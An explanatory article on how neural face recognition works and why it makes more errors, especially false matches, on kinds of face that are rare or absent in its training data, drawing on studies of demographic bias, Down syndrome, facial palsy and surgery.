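# Why face recognition fails on faces missing from its training data, and whether neural networks can tell when an input is unfamiliar

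## How does a network recognise a face it was never trained on?

Face recognition software checks whether two photographs show the same person, or searches a collection of stored faces for the person in a photograph. People unlock phones with it, border officers check travellers against their passports, and police forces search mugshots for suspects. Work on it began in the mid-1960s, when Woodrow Bledsoe and his colleagues had people mark points on each photograph by hand and used a computer to compare them. Takeo Kanade presented the first fully automatic system in 1973. In 2014 researchers at Facebook trained a neural network on photographs of 4,030 people and got much better results than earlier methods had. Most developers adopted neural networks over the next decade. A neural network is a program that passes its input through many layers of simple arithmetic, and training tunes the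 numbers in those layers using examples. By 2023 the leading algorithms could search a mugshot collection of 12 million people and return the right person 99.9 percent of the time, according to *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

That figure comes from standard photographs of cooperative people. Accuracy drops when the photographs are worse, and also for people whose kind of face was rare or absent in the developer's training photographs. The second drop is harder to notice than a blurred picture, because the system's output often looks the same as usual.

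A face can be "missing from the data" in several ways, most of them harmless. Nearly everyone who uses a face recogniser was absent from its training set. The buyer of a new phone almost certainly was, and the phone still unlocks. A person can also be missing from the gallery, the stored faces against which a system searches a new image. Most visitors to a casino are missing from its list of card sharps, and a search for them should return no match. The main problem is under-represented faces, which are faces of a kind that is rare or absent in the training data, whoever the person is. Following a photograph through the system shows why leaving out a kind of face can do much more harm than leaving out an individual.

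### From photograph to decision

The order of the steps has stayed much the same while the components have improved. A detector finds the face in the picture. Software then locates a few landmarks, usually five (the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth). In a step called alignment, it rotates, crops and shrinks the picture until those points are in standard positions. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the method behind much of the current technology, used crops of 112 by 112 pixels. At that size, skin pores and single hairs are no longer visible, nor are many of the moles and scars that a human examiner can use to tell identical twins apart.

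The recognition network turns this crop into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be compared with the embeddings of other face images. ArcFace embeddings have 512 numbers. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026) describes how a surveillance frame of about two million pixel values is reduced to five landmarks, then 12,544 pixels, then 512 numbers and finally one score.

If the system cannot obtain a usable image or embedding of a person, the result is called a failure to enrol. Modern face detectors are also trained on examples, so they can miss an unusual face before the recogniser runs.

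The comparison step computes a similarity score, which measures how close two embeddings are. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between them. Each embedding has length 1, so only its direction counts, and the cosine is found by multiplying the matching entries and adding the products. As an example with only two entries, if one photograph has the embedding (0.6, 0.8) and another has (0.8, 0.6), their cosine is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees. If a third photograph has the embedding (−0.8, 0.6), its cosine with the first is 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, which corresponds to a right angle.

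The operator sets a threshold, and the system declares that two images show the same person if their similarity score is at or above it. A threshold of 0.5 accepts a pair that scores 0.96 and rejects a pair that scores 0, while a threshold of 0.97 rejects both. Operators normally use one threshold for everybody, because a system usually cannot adjust it to the person in front of the camera.

Face recognition has two main uses. Verification is a one-to-one comparison, such as checking whether a traveller is the person in a passport. Identification is a one-to-many search that compares a new image with a whole gallery. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) divides searches into closed retrieval, where the person is known to be in the gallery and the system only has to rank the candidates, and open search, where the system must also be able to reject every candidate.

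Testers measure verification on genuine pairs (two images of one person) and impostor pairs (images of two different people). The standard error rates are listed below as they appear in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) from NIST, the US standards institute, which runs the best-known public tests of face recognition.

| Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| False match rate (FMR) | The share of impostor pairs that the system wrongly accepts |
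| False non-match rate (FNMR) | The share of genuine pairs that the system wrongly rejects |
| False positive identification rate (FPIR) | The share of searches for people not in the gallery that still return someone |
| False negative identification rate (FNIR) | The share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return them |

If a system accepts 1 of 10,000 impostor pairs and rejects 12 of 1,000 genuine pairs, its false match rate (FMR) is 0.01 percent and its false non-match rate (FNMR) is 1.2 percent. The two rates need to be read together because a higher threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR. Testers therefore fix one, usually the FMR, and report the other. The FMR also depends on how the impostor pairs are chosen. NIST recommends pairing people of similar age, sex and ethnicity, which is a harder test than pairing people at random.

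### Training on a fixed list, use on strangers

The network learns to produce embeddings by training on a different task: matching each photograph to the right name from a fixed list of people. MS1MV2, a standard training set, holds 5.8 million images of about 85,000 people. The network's last layer, called the classifying layer, stores one direction for each person, and that person's embeddings should gather around it.

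The training procedure adjusts the network so as to lower a number called the loss, which is large when the sorting goes badly. For a single photograph of person *y*, the ArcFace loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y + m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y + m)} + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

Here θ_y is the angle between the photograph's embedding and the right person's centre, and each θ_j is the angle between the embedding and another listed person's centre. The fraction is the right person's share of the vote, and the loss approaches zero as that share approaches one. The constant *s*, which Deng and colleagues set to 64, makes the vote more decisive. The constant *m* is the margin, which they set to 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees.

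The margin makes training stricter by adding about 29 degrees to the angle between a photograph and its own centre. For example, a photograph might lie 40 degrees from its own centre and 50 degrees from the nearest wrong one. Without a margin, the loss from that wrong centre would be about 0.0004, so training would barely move the photograph. With the margin, the formula treats the 40 degrees as 69, so the wrong centre counts as closer. The loss is then about 18, and training keeps pulling the photograph towards its own centre. The pull weakens only once the photograph is at least 29 degrees closer to its own centre than to any other, which produces tight clusters with wide gaps between them.

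After training, the developer discards the classifying layer, which is the only part of the network with separate numbers for each person in the training data (more than 43 million numbers in total for 85,000 people). The remaining layers turn any face into 512 numbers. To sort many thousands of people correctly across changes in light, age, pose and expression, these layers had to learn to respond mainly to features that distinguish one face from another. If the training data included enough people, and they were varied enough, the same features should also distinguish people who weren't in it.

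A face recognition network can group photographs of strangers by person, at least when the strangers resemble the people it was trained on. Deng and colleagues trained a network on about 10,000 people and measured the angles between its outputs for photographs in a benchmark called Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), after removing anyone who appeared in both sets. The strangers' photographs lay on average 28 degrees from the centre of their own cluster, and the nearest other cluster was about 67 degrees away. For the people in the training set, the figures were 38 and 66 degrees. The strangers' clusters were tighter, probably because LFW is an easy set of photographs.

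### How much does it matter to have been on the list?

A network trained on too few people recognises strangers poorly. In *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition*, Öztürk and Marcel (2026) trained 180 networks on between 1,000 and 206,000 people from one collection of web photographs. Their tests included a set of strangers from four ethnic groups. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false match rate (FMR) equals the false non-match rate (FNMR). Guessing gives 50 percent. For their largest type of network with the ArcFace loss, the rate fell from 34.2 percent after training on 1,000 people to 5.2 percent after 50,000 and 1.5 percent after all 206,000. The number of photographs grew along with the number of people, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

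The same study tested whether embeddings reveal who was in the training set. It compared one person from the training set with one stranger from the same collection to see whose embeddings clustered better. When the training set had 1,000 people, the training person's embeddings almost always did. When it had 100,000, the best of four clustering measures picked out the training person in 64 to 73 percent of cases, where chance would give 50 percent. The embeddings of strangers and training people become harder to tell apart as the training set grows.

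A change in the kind of image can matter more than whether the person was in the training data. Öztürk and Marcel compared frontal photographs of 500 people with a mixture of frontal and profile photographs of the same people. Including profiles loosened the clusters by 0.26 on their scale, compared with 0.21 for absence from training. Profiles are hard for any recogniser, so this is not yet evidence about under-represented faces, but it suggests that testing new people only in familiar kinds of photograph will miss much of the difficulty.

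How much a person gains from being in the training data depends on how strict the system has to be. In *Damnatio Memoriae*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 100,000 people and tested it on 1,000 of them and on 1,000 strangers from the same collection. With the threshold set for a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000, the network accepted essentially all genuine comparisons for the training people and 98.8 percent for the strangers. In a search through a gallery of about 53,000 people, at a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 1 in 10,000, it correctly identified the training people 90.2 percent of the time and the strangers 74.4 percent. Being absent from the training data is therefore roughly harmless for unlocking a phone, but it makes a correct identification less likely in a strict search.

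This also means that some published accuracy figures are too high, because researchers assembled training and test sets independently from photographs of the same celebrities. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data*, found that 46.93 percent of the people in LFW were also in MS1MV2. They retrained six recognisers with and without the shared people and found that the overlap raised average accuracy by 0.04 to 1.01 percentage points, depending on the test set. The effect is negligible for ordinary accuracy on an easy test.

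At strict thresholds, a network makes many more errors on people it was not trained on. In *Contamination at the Operating Point*, Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026) tested one trained network on a collection that shared most of its people with the training set, then removed those people and tested it again. The FNMR rose from 0.46 to 1.65 percent at an FMR of 1 in 10,000, and from 1.38 to 19.14 percent at 1 in a million. The rise comes partly from lower scores for strangers' genuine pairs, and the rest comes from a higher threshold. To reach an FMR of 1 in a million, a tester has to set the threshold just above nearly all impostor scores, so a few very similar-looking pairs determine where it goes. Training pushes apart the people in the training set, so impostor pairs among them rarely score high. Removing the shared people raised the required threshold from 0.34 to 0.53, and many more genuine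 pairs fell below it.

I would not lean too hard on the 19 percent.

The confidence interval runs from 15.8 to 23.8 percent, and the experiment covers only one training collection. Removing the same number of people at random left the error rate almost unchanged, so the smaller test set does not explain the result. But people who are missing from a collection of two million celebrities may also have poorer photographs, and Dai and colleagues did not retrain the network to check. It seems safer to conclude that a threshold that suits the people it was measured on can be wrong for others. When a whole kind of face is missing from training, the network has not been trained to separate such faces, and their embeddings tend to be close together.

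### Unfamiliar inputs and confidence

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source or population than the training data. Such inputs are common in practice because, as the National Academies point out, developers rarely train on images from the place where the system will run. A face is OOD if its kind never occurred in training, but a stranger's face is not OOD in any useful sense if both the face and the photograph are of a familiar kind. Rare kinds of face fall in between, with no sharp boundary.

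Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input itself. A photograph may be so blurred that it would fit either of two brothers, and more training data would not restore the missing detail. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training data, as with an unfamiliar face, and more data would reduce it. A sharp, well-lit passport photograph of an under-represented face can have very little aleatoric uncertainty and a lot of epistemic uncertainty. Taking a better photograph helps with blur but does not fill a gap in the training set. Many systems compute an image quality score, which predicts how useful a face image will be for recognition, but a good photograph of an unfamiliar face may well pass that check.

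A low similarity score can mean that the photographs show different people or that one of them is of poor quality, and you cannot tell which from the score alone. The score is also not a probability, so a cosine similarity of 0.96 does not mean a 96 percent chance that two photographs show the same person. Developers choose their own scales, and the National Academies list some that run from 0 to 1, from 0 to 19,000 and from 2 to 3.

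A number can be read as a probability if it is calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often the answer is right. If a calibrated system gives each of 1,000 pairs of photographs a 90 percent chance of showing the same person, about 900 of them do. A developer can convert scores to probabilities by counting how many pairs with known answers show the same person at each score. The conversion holds for faces and photographs like those in the count. A system that applies it to an under-represented face will still report a confident percentage, even though that percentage is based on few or no comparable faces.

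## What goes wrong when a kind of face is missing from the training data?

Training changes a network only in ways that lower the loss, and the loss depends only on the people in the training set. Suppose hair colour and eye colour help distinguish those people, so the network learns to measure both. In a population where nearly everyone has black hair and brown eyes, those measurements are almost the same for everybody. The network may not measure the details that do distinguish these people, perhaps the fold of the eyelid or the bridge of the nose, because measuring them would hardly have lowered the loss on any training photograph. These people's embeddings are then close together, and impostor pairs among them get high similarity scores.

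The margin in the loss does not prevent this. Once the training photographs are far enough from every wrong centre, the loss is close to zero, and learning more features barely reduces it. *Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning* (2020) makes a similar argument about networks that compare pictures of birds, cars and products. Training compresses each class into fewer directions, which discards features that could have described data from outside the training distribution.

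Some features still carry over to unfamiliar kinds of face, since a measurement that separates the people in the training data may also separate others. *Frequency Matters* (2025) found that leaving African faces out of training reduced accuracy on pairs of African faces from 92.92 to 80.25 percent, a large loss but far from total failure.

In the extreme case, a class has no training photographs at all. A developer can reserve extra directions in the classifying layer for such classes. Every training photograph pushes all the reserved directions away from itself, and nothing pushes them away from each other. An earlier proof showed that the directions of very rare classes merge, and *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (2026) extends it to these empty classes. Something close to this has been found in a real face network. *GIF* (2025), which proposes a different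 way to place the centres, examined a standard network trained on a collection with unequal numbers of photographs per person and found at least two people whose centres nearly coincided. Both results concern the classifying layer, which a deployed system does not use, so finding out whether the embeddings of unfamiliar faces crowd together requires measurement.

### How a small shift multiplies false matches

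This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how crowding affects errors. Two random directions in a 512-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular, so impostor scores are usually near 0. Suppose the scores for a familiar kind of face follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.06, and the operator sets the threshold at 0.20. The threshold is then 3.33 standard deviations above the mean, so about 0.04 percent of impostor pairs exceed it.

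Suppose a kind of face was missing from training, and each such face's embedding has a tenth of its squared length along one direction that all these faces share, with the rest pointing at random. The mean impostor score is then 0.10, and the typical angle between two strangers' embeddings falls from 90 degrees to 84. If the spread of scores stays the same, the threshold is only 1.67 standard deviations above the mean, and about 4.8 percent of impostor pairs exceed it. That is about 110 times as many false matches as when the mean score is 0.

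| Mean impostor score (invented) | FMR at threshold 0.20 | FMR at threshold 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (familiar kind) | 0.043% | 0.0015% |
| 0.03 | 0.23% | 0.012% |
| 0.10 | 4.8% | 0.62% |

A stricter threshold lowers everyone's false match rate (FMR) but increases the ratio between the groups. At a threshold of 0.25, the crowded group has about 400 times as many false matches as the familiar one. The operator could raise the threshold to 0.30, which brings the crowded group's FMR back to 0.04 percent, but the system would then reject more genuine pairs. If genuine pairs' scores have a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.10 (also invented), the share rejected rises from about 0.02 to 0.6 percent.

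Real scores do not follow a bell curve exactly, and false matches depend on the scores at the far end of the curve. In *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) point out that balancing the training data can bring the groups' average scores into line and still leave differences among the few highest impostor scores. They trace part of the problem to the ArcFace loss, which compares each photograph only with stored centres during training. Training therefore never directly penalises a high score between photographs of two different people, although such scores produce false matches when the system is used.

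NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page of results from its public tests, states that false positives vary between groups even when the images are good, because an algorithm's scores for one group are shifted relative to another's. It adds that this "can occur due to under-representation" in the training data, which leaves room for other causes.

### Measuring the crowding

People recognise faces of their own race better than faces of other races, which psychologists call the "other-race effect". One explanation is that faces are represented as points in a "face space", where faces of a familiar kind lie far apart and faces of an unfamiliar kind bunch together. Consistent with this, *Revealing the neural representations underlying other-race face perception* (Shoura, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses recordings of brain activity to link poorer recognition to denser packing of other-race faces.

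Tian, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Multidimensional Face Representation in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network Reveals the Mechanism*, looked for the same pattern in VGG-Face, a recogniser from 2015. Of the 2,271 people in its training set whose photographs were still available, 1,984 were white, 211 black and 52 Asian. The researchers fed in photographs of 300 new people, 100 from each group, and recorded the numbers that the layer just before the classifying layer produced for each person. They measured crowding by the average correlation between a person's numbers and those of the others in the same group, and by the distance between a face and the average of all the faces.

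White faces were the most spread out by both measures, and greater spread was associated with higher accuracy. The researchers gave the network a new last layer and trained it to name the 300 people. It named people correctly more often when their faces lay farther from the average (a correlation of 0.58) and less often when they resembled the rest of their group (−0.46). The number of people from each group in the training set does not fully explain the packing, because black faces were more tightly packed than Asian faces even though the training set had four times as many black people. Something else must also affect the packing, such as the photographs themselves or how far a group's faces differ from the majority's, but the experiment cannot show which.

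Grouping faces by race is different from failing to tell individuals apart. Wang, Sliwinska and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct patterns of neural response to faces from different races in humans*, examined each layer of VGG-Face using 540 photographs of men. Racial differences were clearest in the last three of its 16 layers. In those layers, Asian, black and white faces each resembled their own group more than other groups, to about the same degree, yet the network still performed better at identifying white faces.

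Some grouping of faces by race and gender is normal in commercial systems too. Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity*, tested five commercial algorithms on 333 volunteers. All five gave higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers of the same race and gender than to other pairs of strangers. This clustering accounted for an average of 10 percent of the variation in scores. A commercial iris recogniser showed no such effect. Grouping could arise even with perfectly balanced training data, because members of a group share features. It is a sign of trouble when the system places the faces of one group closer together than those of another.

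VGG-Face is old and was trained without a margin. Newer networks also crowd faces unequally, but less severely. In *DenseFace*, Bultygov, Seliutin and colleagues (2026) built a reference set of 54,000 people, with equal numbers from four racial groups and both sexes, and gave each person one average embedding. For each new face, they found the 128 nearest people in the set and calculated how tightly those neighbours clustered. At first the result hardly varied, because nearly all the embeddings were close to right angles with each other. After subtracting a fixed amount from every angle, which magnifies small differences, they found that African, Asian and Indian faces had denser neighbourhoods than Caucasian faces, and women's faces had denser neighbourhoods than men's.

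The differences were small but large enough to affect error rates. On one test set, with the threshold set for an FMR of 0.1 percent on Caucasian faces, the other groups had roughly five to nine times as many false matches. In the invented example above, a shift of only 0.03 to 0.04 in the mean score would produce an increase of that size. *Towards Fair Face Verification* (2023) reports a similar pattern in the average cosine similarity within each group. It also finds high similarity among the youngest and the oldest people.

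Bultygov and colleagues also found that photographs of a single person spread about equally far in every group. *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition* reports a similar result for strangers from four ethnic groups. Ethnicity explained about 2 percent of the variation in three of its four clustering measures and 12 percent in the fourth. The crowding therefore seems to come mostly from different people lying too close together.

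A network can place a group's faces close together and still tell them apart. When each group had its own threshold, one network in the *DenseFace* tests got 99.48 percent of Asian pairs and 98.50 percent of Caucasian pairs right. With one threshold for everybody, the same network wrongly accepted 7.7 times as many Asian impostor pairs as Caucasian ones. The first test uses a small set of preselected pairs, which may be harder for some groups than for others, but the results suggest that the network had learned to tell Asian faces apart and that its similarity scores for them were shifted upward. A separate threshold for each group would correct that shift, but it would not help if the network had never learned the features that distinguish a group's faces.

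### Is it the faces or the training?

The group whose faces a network places closest together changes with the training data. Anatomical similarity therefore can't easily explain the whole pattern of errors, although NIST considers it the main cause of false positives, and for close relatives that is surely right. In *A specialized face-processing network consistent with the representational geometry* (2015), an early model trained on Asian faces placed those faces farther apart than white ones. Tian and colleagues found the reverse in VGG-Face, which was trained mostly on white faces. When they retrained that network on Asian faces alone, it became more accurate on Asian faces than on white ones.

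Upside-down photographs give a cleaner test, since turning a picture over removes no detail. In *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026) trained 1,224 networks on between 2 and 300,000 upright photographs of white adults, then tested them on people who were not in the training photographs. They measured the chance that two photographs of the same person score higher than two photographs of different people, where guessing gives 0.5. This measure uses no threshold, so it would not fall if all the scores shifted by the same amount.

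The networks did equally badly on upright and inverted white faces when trained on fewer than ten photographs, but did better on the upright ones by 0.18 when trained on tens of thousands. Over the same range, their advantage on white adults grew from 0.016 to 0.175 compared with Asian adults, and from 0.016 to 0.191 compared with infants. These gaps grew because recognition improved steeply for the kind of face the networks were trained on and only modestly for the others.

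The tests on Asian adults and infants were small (80 pairs of Asian faces and 44 photographs of infants), but the inverted test used 3,506 pairs of photographs. It shows that a network not trained on upside-down faces can be bad at telling them apart, even when it distinguishes the same faces well upright. Guy and colleagues did not report how the embeddings were spaced, so the evidence that missing features lead to crowding still comes from the other studies. Guy and colleagues cite Akbari and Dobs (2025), who found that training on both white and Asian faces greatly reduced the performance gap and led the network to represent the two groups in one integrated space.

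### Missed matches and rejected photographs

Two other kinds of failure do not involve crowding. The explanation for them is inferred mostly from how the systems work, and there is much less direct evidence for it.

A network learns to disregard changes that occurred within individual people in its training data, such as changes in light, age and expression. The width of the jaw and the outline of the nose usually stay fixed in one person and differ between people, so the network uses them as marks of identity. But swelling can widen a jaw within a day, and a healing burn can alter the outline of a nose over months. If few people in the training set went through similar changes, the network has not learned that one person can look both ways. The embeddings of the photographs from before and after the change are then far apart, their similarity score falls below the threshold, and the result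 is a false non-match. An expression made lopsided by paralysis could have the same effect. A sign of this problem would be that two photographs from the same week match well, while photographs from before and after the change do not.

Missed matches have more common causes than gaps in the training data, and an investigator should rule those out first. In *UFPR-PEs* (2026), a Brazilian benchmark, a network separated genuine from impostor pairs almost perfectly on sharp frontal photographs. Covered faces, low resolution and profile views lowered the genuine scores so much that many overlapped with impostor scores. NIST mentions underexposed photographs of dark-skinned people, overexposed photographs of fair-skinned people, and cameras not adjusted for very tall or very short people. Any of these can cause more missed matches in one group even if the training data has no gap.

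Women often get both more false matches and more false non-matches than men. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) measured how much of each picture showed the face. In mugshots it was 25 to 45 percent for most women and 45 to 70 percent for most men, partly because women's hair more often covered the ears and the sides of the face. The researchers then masked and selected the photographs so that both sexes showed about the same area of face. Women's false non-match rate dropped to the men's level or slightly below it in the Caucasian and African American groups, and the gap narrowed in the Asian group. Women's false match rate stayed higher. The network was the same throughout, so most of women's extra false non-matches came from hair in the test photographs, and their extra false matches must have had some other cause.

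The remaining failure happens before the recogniser runs. A face detector typically assigns each region of an image a confidence value and discards those below a cut-off. If its training examples all had two visible eyes and a nose of ordinary shape, a face without these features may fall below the cut-off, and the person gets no embedding and no score. This is called a failure to enrol, and it suggests a problem with the detector or the camera. Howard and colleagues report that every capture device in their study failed to obtain images of some volunteers, but do not say whether those people had unusual faces.

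The landmark finder can cause the same problem less obviously. If a face lacks one of the five points it has to place, it may put that point in the wrong place, and alignment will then tilt or stretch the crop. The recogniser returns a low score for the distorted face, and the records show what looks like an ordinary false non-match. Looking at the aligned crop would reveal the mistake.

Failures to enrol are also easy to leave out of accuracy figures, because the FNMR covers only comparisons that took place. If a system cannot enrol 20 of 100 people but matches the other 80 without a mistake, its FNMR is zero, even though a fifth of the people cannot use it.

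## How well does face recognition work for people with rare facial features?

Some facial features are so rare that even a training set of millions of photographs may contain few examples of them. Genetic conditions, burns, paralysis and surgery can produce such features. In *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* (2019), Guo, Kamar and colleagues at Microsoft suggested that face recognition might fail for people with Down syndrome, a cleft lip or other conditions that change the face. They had no measurements and asked other researchers to test the idea.

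### Down syndrome and false matches

Down syndrome results from an extra copy of all or part of chromosome 21 and occurs in about one in 1,000 births. Many people with the condition have slanted eyes, a round face, a flat bridge of the nose and a small chin. For *Testing the Performance of Face Recognition for People with Down Syndrome* (2024), Rathgeb, Ibsen and colleagues collected 1,058 images of 98 people with the condition from 69 YouTube videos. They took a screenshot every five seconds and kept mostly frontal faces, with at least five images of each person. For comparison, they used CelebA, which contains celebrity photographs from the web, and part of FRGCv2, which contains research photographs taken under more controlled conditions.

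MagFace, a program that scores image quality, gave the Down syndrome images an average of 28.40 and the CelebA images of celebrities 28.53. A second program, FaceQnet, gave both sets 0.33. The FRGCv2 photographs scored a little higher on both measures (29.26 and 0.39). A system that used these scores to screen out poor images would therefore have accepted the Down syndrome images about as readily as the CelebA images.

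Rathgeb and colleagues tested three open-source recognisers (AdaFace, ArcFace and MagFace) and two unnamed commercial systems. All five gave much higher similarity scores to impostor pairs of people with Down syndrome than to impostor pairs of celebrities.

| System | Mean impostor score, CelebA | Mean impostor score, Down syndrome | Threshold for 0.1% FMR, CelebA | Threshold for 0.1% FMR, Down syndrome |
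|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaFace | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| ArcFace | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| MagFace | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Commercial system 1 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| Commercial system 2 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

Rathgeb and colleagues do not report how often face recognition would falsely match people with Down syndrome at an ordinary threshold, but their figures allow a rough estimate. With AdaFace, a threshold of 0.20 gives a false match rate of 0.1 percent on CelebA. Pairs of different people with Down syndrome have a mean score of 0.16 and a standard deviation of 0.10, so the threshold is only 0.4 standard deviations above their mean. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the system would accept about 34 percent of these pairs as the same person, some 340 times the rate for celebrities.

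The normal curve seems to be a good enough approximation here. It predicts that AdaFace would need thresholds of 0.39 and 0.47 to reduce the FMR among people with Down syndrome to 1 and 0.1 percent, and the measured thresholds were 0.40 and 0.48. Because the published figures are rounded, the estimate could be anywhere from 30 to 39 percent. The same calculation gives 31 percent for ArcFace and 27 percent for MagFace. I would not use the curve for the commercial systems, because it predicts thresholds well below the measured ones.

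We can draw a weaker conclusion without a curve. AdaFace had a false match rate (FMR) of 1 percent among people with Down syndrome at a threshold of 0.40, and lowering the threshold can't reduce the number of pairs accepted. At 0.20 the FMR must therefore be at least 1 percent, which is ten times the 0.1 percent the operator intended. The same reasoning applies to all five systems.

A higher threshold would reduce the false matches but also reject more genuine pairs, and how many more depends on the photographs. By the same normal-curve estimate, raising AdaFace's threshold from 0.20 to 0.48 would increase the share of genuine CelebA pairs it rejects from about 1 percent to about 24 percent. At 0.48, it would reject only about 0.05 percent of genuine pairs among the controlled FRGCv2 photographs. These figures are for people without Down syndrome.

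The false non-match rate (FNMR) for people with Down syndrome is unknown. Their genuine pairs scored 0.84 on average with AdaFace, against 0.61 for the celebrities, but each person's images came from a single video, with the same lighting, haircut and camera. Rathgeb and colleagues therefore left out the FNMR. They still suggest that people with Down syndrome should not expect more rejections than others, which seems too optimistic, because a passport gate compares photographs taken years apart and frames from one video don't test that.

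### Missing training data or real resemblance?

The study does not show that missing training data caused the high scores. Part of the difference may come from the comparison set, CelebA, which consists of celebrities. If some of them were in the recognisers' training data, a threshold measured on them would be too low for strangers. FRGCv2 is less likely to have this problem, and its threshold for an FMR of 0.1 percent with AdaFace was 0.25. At that threshold, the estimated FMR for people with Down syndrome falls from 34 to 18 percent, still far above 0.1 percent.

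The choice of pairs also matters. Rathgeb and colleagues do not report matching impostor pairs by sex, age or ethnicity, and pairs from the same group usually score higher than random pairs. If the people in the YouTube videos were more alike in age or ethnicity than the celebrities, that alone would raise their scores somewhat. The sample is also small, since 98 people form only 4,753 pairs however many images each person has. The threshold for an FMR of 0.1 percent may therefore depend on a few very similar-looking pairs. The mean score, which rose in all five systems, is much less sensitive to a few unusual pairs.

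A harder objection is that people with Down syndrome do share facial features, so their faces may be more alike than those of two random celebrities. Research on other genetic conditions makes this plausible. In *Computer face-matching technology using two-dimensional photographs accurately matches the facial gestalt* (2017), Dudding-Byth, Baxter and colleagues tested a recogniser developed for police use and trained on more than 3 million faces. They gave it 1,600 images of people with one of ten genetic syndromes, not including Down syndrome, and 2,081 images of other people. For each syndrome image, they removed any other photographs of the same person and checked which remaining face the software ranked first.

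For 110 of 183 images of people with Williams syndrome, the closest match was another person with the syndrome. Chance would have produced about 11. For nine of the ten syndromes, more than half of the images most closely matched someone with the same syndrome. Doctors also see the resemblance. For 154 of 195 images of people with Kabuki syndrome, at least two of three clinical geneticists said they would have considered that diagnosis from the photograph alone, although they already knew the diagnosis.

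This shows that the resemblance is real, but it may not account for all of the false matches. As with race, a network could group people by syndrome and still tell individuals apart. Parents and friends can tell people with Down syndrome apart, so the differences must be visible, at least in person to someone who knows them. A crop of 112 by 112 pixels may not preserve enough of those differences.

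Software that guesses a person's gender and age instead of matching faces also makes more errors on people with Down syndrome. In *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025, first presented in 2023), Rondina, Vinci and colleagues tested two such commercial services, Amazon's Rekognition and ClarifAI, on 200 images of people with Down syndrome and 200 of other people. Both services got the gender right for 85 percent of the men and boys with Down syndrome, against 94 percent (Rekognition) and 97 percent (ClarifAI) in the comparison group. About 5 percent of the guesses for men and boys with Down syndrome were wrong despite a reported confidence of 99 percent or more.

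The services also mistook adults for children. Of 51 images of people with Down syndrome in their twenties, ClarifAI placed 17 in an age range below 20, compared with 2 of 25 in the other group. Overall, though, only about half of the age estimates were right for either group. Rondina and colleagues blame the training data for these errors, but a round face and a small chin are also typical of children, so the age errors, like the false matches, could come partly from anatomy.

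Retraining a recogniser with many faces of people with Down syndrome, then testing it on other people with the condition, would separate the two explanations. If impostor scores fell sharply while the network still accepted genuine pairs, missing data would be a large part of the cause. Rathgeb and colleagues recommend adding such faces to training sets but did not try it.

The closest study to that experiment tested landmark-finding software on people with facial palsy, a weakness or paralysis of the face. Guarin, Yunusova and colleagues (2019), in *Toward an Automatic System for Computer-Aided Assessment in Facial Palsy*, started with a standard landmark finder trained on 11,500 photographs of healthy people. Its average error, relative to the distance between the eyes, was 8.56 for patients with palsy on one side of the face and 7.09 for healthy people. When they retrained the method on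 1,440 photographs of 180 patients, the error for new patients fell to 6.03.

All the photographs came from one clinic, but the improvement seems to come from training on faces with palsy rather than from adapting to that clinic's way of taking pictures. Healthy people had been photographed making the same standard expressions, and the software's error on their faces barely changed after retraining (from 7.09 to 6.87). The test covered only ten patients, and the researchers had excluded people with gross facial deformities. Better landmarks should give a recogniser a better-aligned crop, but Guarin and colleagues did not measure recognition.

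### Faces that surgery has changed

Surgery raises a different problem, because the system has to match a changed face to an old photograph. In 2010, the best of six methods ranked the right person first in only 54.2 percent of searches that matched photographs from before and after surgery. Rathgeb, Dogan and colleagues (2020), in *Plastic Surgery*, ran ArcFace on images from the same collection, and it succeeded in 99.51 percent of searches.

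They also gathered better photographs, close to passport standard, of 638 people before and after cosmetic operations. With thresholds set for a false match rate of 0.1 percent on people who had not had surgery, a commercial system accepted every genuine pair and ArcFace rejected two (0.31 percent). On the study's rescaled measure, ArcFace's mean genuine score fell from 0.73 for people without surgery to 0.58 for photographs taken before and after it, still well above the threshold of 0.36. Operations on the bones of the face, such as the jaw and cheekbones, brought genuine scores closest to impostor scores.

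A more recent test with a stricter threshold had a similar result. In *Automated Assessment of Aesthetic Outcomes in Facial Plastic Surgery*, Varghaei, Abraham-Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) ran AdaFace on before-and-after photographs of 1,259 patients, which surgeons had posted on Instagram. It accepted 99.6 percent of genuine pairs at an FMR of 0.01 percent. Surgeons choose which results to post, and they may have retouched some of the pictures.

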